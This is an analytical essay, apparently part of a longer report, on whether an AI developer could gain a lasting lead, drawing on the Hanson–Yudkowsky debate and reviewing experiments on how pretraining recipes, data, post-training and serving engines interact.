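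But if resources set companies apart, one company could still win unless budgets stay comparable. Hanson's own list of conditions includes a reason to doubt that they will, since a developer that wins one round may have more to spend on the next. Ideas and computation also aren't fully separate. Developers need chips to test ideas, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, those with more chips gain more from the same algorithm. A researcher who changes jobs takes along knowledge of a method, but not the old employer's data or computing cluster.

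Firms might also keep secrets better if they tried harder. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky said that organisations can keep secrets if they spend more money on it, and gave the US National Security Agency as an example. Hanson asked why firms don't already do this. One possible answer is that secrecy was not worth the cost when a lead over competitors was worth less.

A firm with a lasting advantage does not necessarily take the whole market. In the same debate, Yudkowsky raised the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that a supplier of digital copies of human brains would soon control the market if its copies ran 10% faster than its competitors'. He then cited a study that found some factories were five times as productive as others, and that the less efficient ones took ten years to go out of business. He conceded that a 10% advantage would probably not be enough in practice, but he attributed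 this only to the inefficiency of markets.

### Which premises have held up

Large language models have converged, as Hanson predicted. Most are transformers, and developers often start from each other's published designs, so the variety of architectures that Yudkowsky saw as a barrier has largely disappeared. Yudkowsky also observed in 2008 that nobody was buying ready-made learned content. Developers can now download something close to it, a trained base model, and build on it.

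Yudkowsky's apple example still holds inside the models. Developers have no routine way to move knowledge of chemistry from one model's parameters into a model with a different architecture. They can sometimes average the parameters of models trained from the same base, which resembles the exception he allowed. Otherwise they copy a whole model or pass knowledge on as text. Rivals can therefore share whole models, data and methods more easily than parts of a trained model.

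Both men were partly wrong about how machines would acquire knowledge. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. Language models have come much further by that route than he expected, without a hand-built store of facts like Cyc's. But he was right that AI would have to inherit a great deal of accumulated human content, which it did through human writing. Yudkowsky expected a small group of programmers and then a huge pool of electronic data to be enough. He was closer to right about the data, but he rejected neural networks and criticised plans to buy a great deal of computing power and run the best available networks on it. Developers have since done much the same thing, and Hanson's remark about cheap hardware and old methods has proved more accurate.

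The evidence on whether a deep insight could put one project far ahead is mixed. The transformer was a large architectural advance, so AI progress has included at least one large step. But Google researchers published it in 2017, and other developers, including OpenAI, built on it. A deep insight can thus spread without giving its inventor a lasting lead. The leading commercial developers now publish far less, so a similar advance might spread more slowly today.

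The record of firms copying each other has not tested Yudkowsky's central claim, that an AI could improve itself faster than anyone else could copy it. Human researchers have driven progress in language models for most of the models' history, and that progress has been fairly smooth, which by his own standard counts somewhat against him. But in the copying model, if automated research let the leader double its performance every month while the rival's own progress and the three-month delay stayed the same, the gap in the first row would grow from 1.15 times to nearly seven times.

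## Experiments on combining data and recipe improvements in pretraining

Gundlach and colleagues found that the combined gain from changes within a pretraining recipe was smaller than the product of their separate gains. In a later experiment, also on small models, better data and better recipes helped largely independently of each other.

### Undoing the changes in a modern recipe

An ablation removes one part of a working design to measure what that part contributed. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about one nine-thousandth the size of the larger Olmo 3 model. They trained each altered version on 20 tokens of web text per parameter, tried several learning rates, and recorded how much computation it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. At a loss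 of 5.3, a model's predictions are still about as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely tokens.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation (the non-linear function inside each layer) | GeLU activation | 1.17× |
| Rotary position encoding (which tells the model the order of the tokens) | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| Normalisation (rescaling the numbers) before each layer's calculation | Normalisation after it | 1.87× |
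| RMSNorm, a simpler kind of normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |

The team then built a "Retro" transformer that went back to the older activation, position encoding, normalisation and learning-rate schedule together. The estimated efficiency gains from the individual changes multiply to 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. For the whole path from an LSTM to the modern transformer, the estimates multiply to 21.7, but the team measured a gain of 7.9 times.

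When gains multiply, their logarithms add, so the share of the predicted gain that survived in the first test is

log 1.33 / log 3.55 ≈ 0.23.

The share in the second test is about 67%. A share of 100% would mean that the changes combine fully, and 0% would mean that together they achieve nothing.

These figures come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. A footnote gives the values from individual training runs, which are quite different.

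| Comparison | Product of single gains | Measured gain | Share of predicted log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retro to modern transformer, fitted curves | 3.55× | 1.33× | 23% |
| Retro to modern transformer, individual runs | 3.55× | 2.7× | 78% |
| LSTM to modern transformer, fitted curves | 21.7× | 7.9× | 67% |
| LSTM to modern transformer, individual runs | 21.7× | 5.9× | 58% |

The 23% is the most striking of these numbers and probably the least reliable. The single gains appear to come from individual runs, so the 2.7× figure is a closer match, and it suggests that the combination achieved more than three quarters of the predicted gain. The longer path adds little separate evidence because its prediction includes a factor of about 6 for the step from the LSTM to the Retro transformer, which the team measured as a whole. In the fitted results, the predicted gain exceeds the measured gain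 by the same factor, about 2.7, in both tests.

Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by comparison with cars. A Model T engine might run far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the parts around it weren't designed for it. Judging engines by that swap would exaggerate how much they have improved. Similarly, removing one modern component from a recipe may do more harm than its share of the total gain would suggest.

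If this explanation is right, the components work better together, which affects how much a rival gains by copying only some of them. Suppose an old design has an efficiency of 1, adding either of two new parts alone leaves it at 1, and adding both raises it to 2. A rival that copied only one part would gain nothing. Yet removing either part from the finished design halves its efficiency, so ablations would show a 2× gain for each part, and multiplying those gains would give 4× for the pair instead of the actual 2×. If the parts instead had overlapping effects, removing one would reduce efficiency only slightly because the other would make up for most of the loss, and the product of the single gains would be too low.

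Imperfect tuning could also cause the shortfall. The Retro transformer was tuned over eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes, while the single ablations had a much narrower search and may have done better with more tuning. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better hyperparameters could shrink some of their gaps, and they cite later work that nearly closed the gap between stochastic gradient descent and Adam through better tuning. Even so, a change that helps only after retuning is not fully modular, because the adopter has to do the retuning, though that is usually much less work than a redesign.

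### Crossing recipes with datasets

A crossed design measures the effect of each part in several setups, whereas an ablation measures it in only one. In the smallest crossed design, researchers train four models, one for each combination of old or new recipe and old or new dataset. Suppose the old recipe and old data score 40, the new recipe alone raises this to 44, and the new data alone raises it to 50. If the two gains are independent, the new recipe and new data together should score 54, and any difference from that is the interaction between them.

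An experiment from September 2026 used this design on a seven-by-seven grid, with one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The datasets run from OpenWebText, which holds pages that Reddit users linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection whose makers used a trained classifier to pick useful pages. The researchers used one tokeniser throughout and fitted learning rates for the recipes. They could not compare losses because predicting each dataset is a different problem, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests with mostly multiple-choice questions.

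At a budget of 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual unit of training computation), six years of improvements brought a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0× for data and 3.7× for recipes. The data figure is surprisingly high, since Gundlach and colleagues took at most 3× from the literature and called even that highly uncertain. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. The Pile, which mixes 22 sources including patents and medical papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because models familiar with ordinary English web pages score better on OLMES.

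To test for independence, the researchers trained one model for each of the 49 pairings at about a third of that budget. They then modelled each score as the sum of an average, a recipe effect and a data effect. This formula accounts for 88% of the variance in the scores. The other 12% contains both interactions and noise, and one run per pairing is not enough to separate them.

The 88% figure slightly overstates how well the formula fits. The formula has 13 adjustable numbers for 49 scores, so it would explain about a quarter of the variance even if the scores were random. The standard correction for this lowers 88% to 84%. The percentage also depends on how much the datasets differ. If changing the data moves scores a lot, the data effect alone explains most of the variance, and even a sizeable interaction accounts for only a small share.

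Measured in computation, the gains overlap more than the scores suggest. The researchers also compared the 2019 recipe and dataset directly with the 2025 pair and found a joint gain of 1.57× a year. Over six years this comes to

1.57⁶ ≈ 15,

whereas 12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44. The joint gain is about 71% of the predicted log gain, not far from the 78% in Gundlach and colleagues' individual runs. Adding one standard deviation to the yearly figure raises the 15 only to about 20. One possible reason for the shortfall is that the new pair needs only a fifteenth of the old pair's computation to match it, and the new recipe may help less at such a small budget.

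The two experiments' results can both be right because the experiments tested different interactions. Gundlach and colleagues split a recipe into components and kept the data fixed. The crossed experiment kept each recipe whole, with its components already adjusted to one another, and varied the data. Components may depend heavily on each other inside a recipe while the recipe as a whole depends only moderately on the data, much as cubicles in one of Simon's rooms affect each other more than they affect the next room. A rival that obtained a leader's dataset could then expect much of the benefit with its own recipe, but if it copied a recipe, it would do better to copy all of it than only some components.

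Even at this level, data and recipe were not completely separable. Training with the researchers' version of the GPT-3 recipe was unstable on the Pile, with sudden jumps in the size of the model's updates.

Neither experiment resembles how developers build commercial models. The recipes and datasets were public, so they leave out whatever leading developers keep private. The best data for tests of advanced mathematics or programming might differ from the best data for OLMES. None of the models had post-training, which has brought many of the recent gains in ability. The crossed experiment left out synthetic data, which is text that models generate for training. It also captures little of what may be the main benefit of recipes, which is keeping very large runs stable and affordable.

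### Gains that change with scale

A small experiment can also miss gains that appear only in large runs. When Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, they found that the transformer's advantage grew with computation. They set aside a loss of 1.9 that no model can remove, and fitted the rest as a power of computation. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's compute-equivalent gain grows in proportion to

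*C*^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ *C*^0.39,

where *C* is the transformer's own computation. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The Retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, so the newer components seem to help about equally at every size.

At 1.3 × 10²² operations, the team's figure for a notable model in 2023, the fitted curves imply a gain of 352× from the move from LSTMs to early transformers. A better balance between model size and data multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else the team counts multiplies it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360×. On a log scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. The match with the 88% in the crossed experiment is a coincidence.

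These estimates rest on an extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI called heroic when it discussed an earlier version of the paper. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the extrapolation matters by holding the fitted loss at 10¹⁶ operations constant and changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, and the two large changes accounted for most of it throughout. The finding that transformers gain more at scale is therefore much more reliable than the 352× figure.

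The 3.7× gain from balancing model size and data comes from correcting a mistaken scaling rule. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the computation would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and data should grow equally, in this case by about 3.2 times each. Later researchers traced the discrepancy partly to the small models in the first study. The mistaken rule wasted little computation at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had tested, but more as models grew.

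The research group Forethought thinks that Gundlach and colleagues may understate the role of scale. They count mixture-of-experts designs as a fixed 2× gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites two papers that found the gain grows with computation. One estimates 7× at 10²² operations and the other 20× at 10²⁰, so how fast the gain grows is less certain than whether it grows. Forethought also cites a paper that found data filtering helped small runs, but that with enough computation it was best not to filter at all. If that result holds widely, part of the 12.0× gain from data would disappear in a frontier run.

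It is easy to overstate how much a scale-dependent method adds to a lead. Suppose a leader has ten times its rival's computation. If both train LSTMs, the rival's removable loss is

10^0.067 ≈ 1.17

times the leader's. If both switch to transformers, the ratio rises to 10^0.093 ≈ 1.24. The leader gets far more than its rival from the switch when both measure the gain against LSTMs, and its advantage in performance does widen, but only modestly. In transformer terms its advantage in computation is still tenfold.

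Scale may matter more for discovering such methods. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method can look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test and still be valuable in a large run, so a developer with little computation may reject it. Forethought argues that large budgets make such methods easier to notice. In its example, if nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would easily beat an LSTM at today's budgets. A follower also has less need to discover methods itself, because it can learn from a leader's successful large run which ones are worth trying.

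### Carrying results and settings from small models to large ones

No developer can give every team a full-size training run, so teams working in parallel depend on proxies, which are smaller models whose results they expect to carry over to the full-size model. Research on architecture gives some reason for caution about that expectation. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer in one shared setting and found that most did not help.

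In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent repeated the exercise with newer proposals. They trained 20 designs, including the unmodified baseline, at 1.2 billion parameters, using the same data and settings. They ran the baseline three times to measure how much scores vary by chance. After correction for the number of comparisons, only two changes clearly beat the baseline. One of the two failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

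For every change that trained successfully at 3 billion parameters, the small runs had correctly shown whether it would help or hurt. But they didn't predict which of the helpful changes would help most. The rank correlation between the two sizes was −0.27. Loss was also a poor predictor of test scores for changes to attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens. One such change raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 percentage points.

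Zhao and colleagues measured what a developer gets by adding a published part to an existing stack without retuning the settings for each design. Most parts brought no clear benefit. A careful developer would retune, and might then benefit from some of the parts that did not help here.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) retuned the settings for eleven optimisers on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Inventors of new optimisers had often claimed to train twice as fast as AdamW, but the paper found that tuning the learning rate alone could double the speed of a commonly used AdamW baseline. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were up to 1.4 times as fast at 0.1 billion parameters and only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A developer that adopted one of them after a small test would probably get a smaller speedup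 on larger models than the test suggested.

The same experiments show that the choice of optimiser interacts with the rest of the recipe. AdamW worked best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) of about 0.1, while the similar optimiser Lion needed about 0.6. The best optimiser also depended on the amount of data per parameter. Muon did best when this was low, but Kron and Soap did better at eight times the usual amount.

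Retuning a full-size model by trial and error costs too much, so researchers look for rules that carry settings from small models to large ones. The best known is the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021. Each output of a layer adds up contributions from all the inputs, so the same small change to every weight has a larger total effect in a wider layer. μP compensates by adjusting the starting weights and dividing the learning rate by the layer's width, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026). If 0.01 is the best rate for the hidden layers of a small model, a model 16 times as wide would use

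0.01 / 16 = 0.000625.

Such a rule works as an interface between teams, since one team can tune a small model and pass on settings for the large one. But it holds only for the changes its theory covers. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) reports that the best settings need adjusting for longer training runs. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that μP helps mainly early in training, unless developers also adjust weight decay.

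A new architecture may need a new rule for setting hyperparameters. In *GQA-μP*, Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived what they believe is the first such rule for grouped-query attention, a variant that saves memory when a model is running. Researchers are still working out why the original rule succeeds. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, find that with the AdamW optimizer, most of the benefit comes from a higher learning rate in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers. A rival that copies a published architecture without its owner's private rules may therefore have to work them out again.

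### Choosing data with small runs

Data teams rely on proxies more than anyone, because they have many candidate datasets to compare. In *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute for AI tested the practice by training 1,050 models on 25 datasets, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Ranking the datasets with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two would be better at 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time. A 150-million-parameter model takes about 2% as much computation to train as a 1-billion-parameter one.

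The team also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several small model sizes, but none led to better decisions than using a single size with the same amount of computation. Extrapolation should have an advantage, because results from one size can't show that a dataset that does worse at small sizes will do better at larger ones. Such reversals seemed frequent, although noise in the scores made it hard to tell which were real.

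How accurately small models predicted the better dataset depended on the test. Very small models were enough for ARC and MMLU, two sets of school and general-knowledge questions, while HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, needed much larger ones. Small models rarely get programming problems right, but the probability they give to the correct answer still predicted about 80% of the time which dataset would do better on programming. For mathematics, the same method's predictions of the final scores stayed close to chance.

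All of these runs used standard rules to set the learning rate for each size, whatever the dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that real developers tune the large model's settings to its dataset. A data team first compares candidate datasets on small models with fixed settings, and a separate training team then tunes the large model for the winner. The data team should therefore look for the dataset that will be best after tuning, which may not be the one that wins under the fixed settings.

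Wang and colleagues compared a well-known web dataset, DCLM, with a version that had more of its repeated text removed. On a model of 125 million parameters, the original won at one common learning rate, and the cleaned version won at a slightly higher one. To explain how this can happen, they consider a single training step with learning rate η. The improvement on the text used for testing is roughly

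*a*η − *b*η²,

where *a* measures how well the training data points the model in the right direction and *b* measures the harm from overshooting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dataset A has *a* = 10 and *b* = 40, and dataset B has *a* = 8 and *b* = 10.

| Learning rate η | Improvement with dataset A | Improvement with dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.079 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

At very low learning rates, the second term almost vanishes and the ranking depends only on *a*. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the large models separately for each one. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 when the small models used ordinary learning rates, and above 0.92 when they used low enough rates. If the data team kept only the few datasets ranked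 highest by proxies trained at ordinary rates, the large model's loss could be more than 0.25 higher than with the best dataset.

This sensitivity is consistent with the crossed experiment, which compared datasets that were often years apart. The differences between them were large enough to show up under almost any recipe. A data team usually chooses between similar versions of a dataset, and an interaction between data and recipe that is too small to matter over six years of progress can easily reverse that choice.

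Both studies of data selection tested models with at most 1 billion parameters. The largest *DataDecide* runs used about 7 × 10²⁰ operations. Today's largest runs use about 10²⁶, more than 100,000 times as many, according to a policy proposal that Forethought discusses. The low learning rate lets a data team keep working separately, but Wang and colleagues regard it as a temporary fix. They argue that data and training settings are so strongly coupled that developers should eventually optimise them together.

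## Experiments on how pretraining, post-training and serving affect one another

A post-training team can run its methods on almost any base model without changing its software. But a method that adds ten points to one model's score may add nothing to another's, and developers' tests of base models don't always predict which will happen. The software that serves a model to users also affects post-training, because reinforcement learning uses the same kind of software to produce the answers the model learns from.

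### Meaningless rewards that work on one family of models

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model writes several answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the questions and settings fixed and replaced the correct rewards with progressively worse ones. Before this training, their model, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 49.4% on a set of 500 mathematics problems.

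| Answers that earn a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that agree with the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers that match a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Answers picked at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The team repeated the training on other models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo 2 families. Rewarding wrong answers also helped the general-purpose Qwen models. On Llama and OLMo 2, rewarding wrong answers or giving rewards at random almost never helped and sometimes lowered the score. The OLMo 2 models improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers.

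The explanation seems to lie in a habit that Qwen2.5-Math picked up in pretraining. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%, which together give the starting score:

0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 ≈ 49.4.

After training, even with random rewards, more than 90% of the answers contained code. If the model had switched to code for every answer and its code answers had stayed as accurate as before, its score would have risen 11.5 points, to 60.9%. That is about half the gain from training with random rewards.

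Shao and colleagues then made several models begin every answer with a sentence announcing a solution in Python, without any further training.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Python prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | 7.8% |

The additive formula that fitted the pretraining grid of data and recipes would not fit here, because the same change improves some models and makes others worse.

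Random rewards favour no answer on average, so it is odd that they teach a model anything. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, clipping stops a token with a probability of 0.9 from falling below 0.72, but it never limits the token's rise, because a 20% increase would take the probability above 1. Random rewards therefore tend to make common tokens more common, and the model does more of what it already did often. When the team removed clipping, the gains no longer appeared reliably.

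Other researchers suspect that the model had memorised test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to contaminated training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training activates memorised shortcuts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. One result in the original experiments is consistent with memorisation. On the 2024 edition of the AIME competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 edition, whose questions postdate all the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

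The starting score was also unusually easy to beat. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat what ordinary prompting achieves without further training.

Whichever explanation is right, the gain depended on the base model as well as the method. Shao and colleagues also tested two published training methods that had worked well on Qwen, but they rarely helped other model families. A rival that copied either method and used it on its own base model might have concluded that the method didn't work.

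### Preparing a base model for reinforcement learning

Training with correct rewards can also fail. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same GRPO training, with correct rewards, to 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama base models. Qwen improved on both easy and hard mathematics tests, and its answers grew steadily longer. Llama improved only slightly and got worse on one test. It tended to give a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit.

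The team tried to repair Llama with mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses a narrower selection of data. Trial runs of 20 billion tokens showed that the choice of data affected the results of reinforcement learning more than it affected the base model's scores. The base model scored only slightly better after training on MegaMath-Web-Pro than on FineMath-4plus, another collection of mathematical web pages. But reinforcement learning then brought a significant gain with MegaMath-Web-Pro and only a marginal one with FineMath-4plus.

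Base-model scores were also misleading in a longer run. The base model scored about the same after 70 billion tokens of mid-training as after 100 billion, but the 100-billion-token version did better after reinforcement learning. A pretraining team that judged only the base model would have seen little reason to continue past 70 billion tokens.

The final recipe used 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, followed by 20 billion that included worked solutions. After reinforcement learning, the best 3-billion-parameter version matched Qwen's model of the same size. The 220 billion tokens are less than 4% of the roughly 6 trillion in Olmo 3's pretraining mix, so a developer with an unsuitable base model may be able to fix it without pretraining a new one.

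However, the repair also required changes to reinforcement learning. Long worked solutions made the model better at reasoning but made reinforcement learning unstable. Performance dropped suddenly and answers ran to the length limit, so the team had to change the prompt and raise the maximum answer length in steps during reinforcement learning. Some of the worked solutions came from DeepSeek's models, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could have made the repair with its own data alone. The team ran reinforcement learning only on models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, and only on mathematics.

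### What the base model has to contain

Outsiders don't know exactly what data Qwen and Llama were pretrained on, so experiments on those models can't isolate the effect of each training stage. To avoid this problem, Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic word problems for *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations it needs, and counted a correct answer as a failure if any step in the reasoning was wrong.

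The first base model was pretrained on problems of 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty and let the model try each test problem up to 128 times. On the kind of problems used in pretraining, reinforcement learning made the first attempt more reliable but didn't increase the share the model could solve in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, extended its range, raising the share it could solve in 128 attempts by up to 42 percentage points.

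Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing training problems that the model usually fails but can solve when given several attempts. Problems chosen this way suit only one base model at one stage of its training. A rival that obtained a leader's problems would have to sort them again for its own model, but that is much less work than writing them.

The second experiment varied the base models' pretraining data. All the models learned problems of every difficulty in one setting, such as animals in a zoo. They saw a second setting, such as teachers in a school, only in the simplest two-operation problems or not at all. Reinforcement learning then covered both settings at every difficulty. Models failed to learn the second setting if it made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but at 1% they learned to solve even its 20-operation problems.

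This suggests that the two teams can work separately under a fairly simple agreement, in which the pretraining team makes sure the data covers the basic skills in each field and the post-training team builds on them. The 1% figure probably won't carry over to commercial models. It amounts to about 100 million tokens here but would be 60 billion in a run like Olmo 3's, and the experiment can't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters.

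Computing budgets are harder to separate. In the third experiment, the researchers divided a fixed budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Spending most of it on mid-training gave the most reliable first attempts on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, while spending most of it on reinforcement learning worked better on the hardest problems. On those problems, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. Someone therefore has to set the budgets of the mid-training and reinforcement learning teams together, based on what the product is for.

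### When more pretraining makes a worse product

A pretraining team can also train a model for so long that it does worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an earlier and much smaller relative of Olmo 3, to follow instructions, using the best learning rate for each. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on a public set of assistant conversations, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token one. It also did about 2% worse on several general tests, which put it level with a version trained on half as many tokens.

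To find out why, the researchers added random noise to the parameters of even smaller models. The longer a model had trained, the more damage the same amount of noise did. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate followed the same pattern. Early in pretraining, extra text helps the model more than this growing fragility harms it, but later the harm can outweigh the benefit. Smaller adjustments during fine-tuning reduce the damage, though the model then learns less of its new task.

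The result may not apply to the largest models. With the same fine-tuning, Springer and colleagues found no decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, whereas the larger Olmo 3 model was trained on fewer than 200. If this ratio is what matters, the problem mainly affects small models that developers train for a long time to make them cheap to serve. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning.

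A developer can deal with this leak locally by fine-tuning several saved versions and keeping the one that gives the best finished model. The Olmo 3 team did something similar when it put candidate base models through some post-training before choosing among them. The extra tests cost far less than another pretraining run, but the pretraining team needs a reasonable copy of the post-training recipe to run them.

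### Two engines that disagree about the same token

Serving software affects training because most developers use two separate programs, or engines, for reinforcement learning. The sampling engine is built to write text quickly, much as it would for users. The training engine is built to adjust parameters. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The sampling engine writes answers, choosing each token according to the model's probabilities.
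2. A checker assigns the rewards.
3. The training engine works out the probability of each token again and adjusts the parameters.
4. The sampling engine receives the new parameters.

Both engines hold the same parameters, so they would produce the same results in exact arithmetic. But computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. The engines add in different orders because the sampling engine produces one token at a time, while the training engine processes a whole answer at once.

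Take a single token with invented numbers. The model is choosing between tokens A and B, and both engines give B a score of 20. BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, can only represent scores of this size in steps of 0.125. Suppose the sampling engine rounds A's score up to 20.125 and the training engine rounds it down to 20. The sampling engine then gives A a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−0.125)) ≈ 0.531,

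while the training engine gives it 0.5. In 1,000 samples, A appears about 531 times instead of 500. If A leads to a reward, training counts that reward about 6% too often.

The error looks small, but an answer may contain thousands of tokens. If each token's probability differs by about 1% in a random direction, the typical difference over 10,000 tokens is

√10,000 × 1% = 100%

on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 2.7 for the answer as a whole. The parameter updates then no longer follow the training engine's own probabilities, and the errors can build up until training collapses.

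Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a second problem in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. Training optimises the model's parameters for the training engine, but users get the model as the sampling engine runs it, and those parameters may not be the best ones for that engine.

### Fixes on one side of the interface

The simplest correction is to weight each sample differently. In the example, multiplying A's samples by 0.5/0.531 ≈ 0.94 brings 531 back to 500. Qi and colleagues estimate that existing versions of this correction add about 25% to the cost of training. Correcting token by token leaves some bias. Correcting whole answers removes it, but the weights then vary so much that learning is slow. Neither method helps with the second problem, the difference between the trained model and the one users get.

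The paper's own remedy is to change the number format from BF16 to FP16. Both use 16 bits, but FP16 uses more of them for precision, so its steps are eight times finer. In the example, a one-step disagreement would give A a probability of 0.504 instead of 0.531. FP16 has a smaller range, however. The largest number it can hold is about 66,000, whereas BF16 goes up to about 3 × 10³⁸. BF16 became standard because its wide range makes pretraining more stable. A choice that suits pretraining therefore causes trouble in reinforcement learning, where the wide range is less useful because the model's numbers have already settled into a narrower one.

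The switch takes a few lines of code. Qi and colleagues report that it made training steadier and faster with several algorithms, model families and software frameworks. The benefit comes from the closer agreement between the engines, not from better answers at higher precision, since a small test model scored about the same on competition problems in either format.

In mixture-of-experts models, a rounding difference between the training and inference engines can also change which expert receives a token when two experts have nearly equal router scores. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, using about 20 million tokens of answers to mathematics problems. About 10% of the routers selected different experts in the two engines, and 94% of tokens went to a different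 expert in at least one layer.

Their fix is to record which experts the sampling engine uses and make the training engine use the same ones. This roughly halved a standard measure of the disagreement between the two engines, bringing it close to the level of a model without experts. The table shows results for one version of the model on four mathematics tests, over at most 180 training steps.

| Method | Best average score | Step at which training collapsed |
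|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.2 | 60 |
| GRPO with reweighting | 66.2 | 105 |
| GRPO with replayed routing | 71.8 | No collapse |
| GRPO with both | 70.1 | No collapse |

Replay lengthened training by only 3.45%. It also prevented a collapse on software tasks, where the score rose from 31.8% to 38.6%. Adding reweighting to replay didn't help, presumably because replay had left little disagreement to correct. The benefits of the two fixes overlap, as those of the pretraining improvements did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

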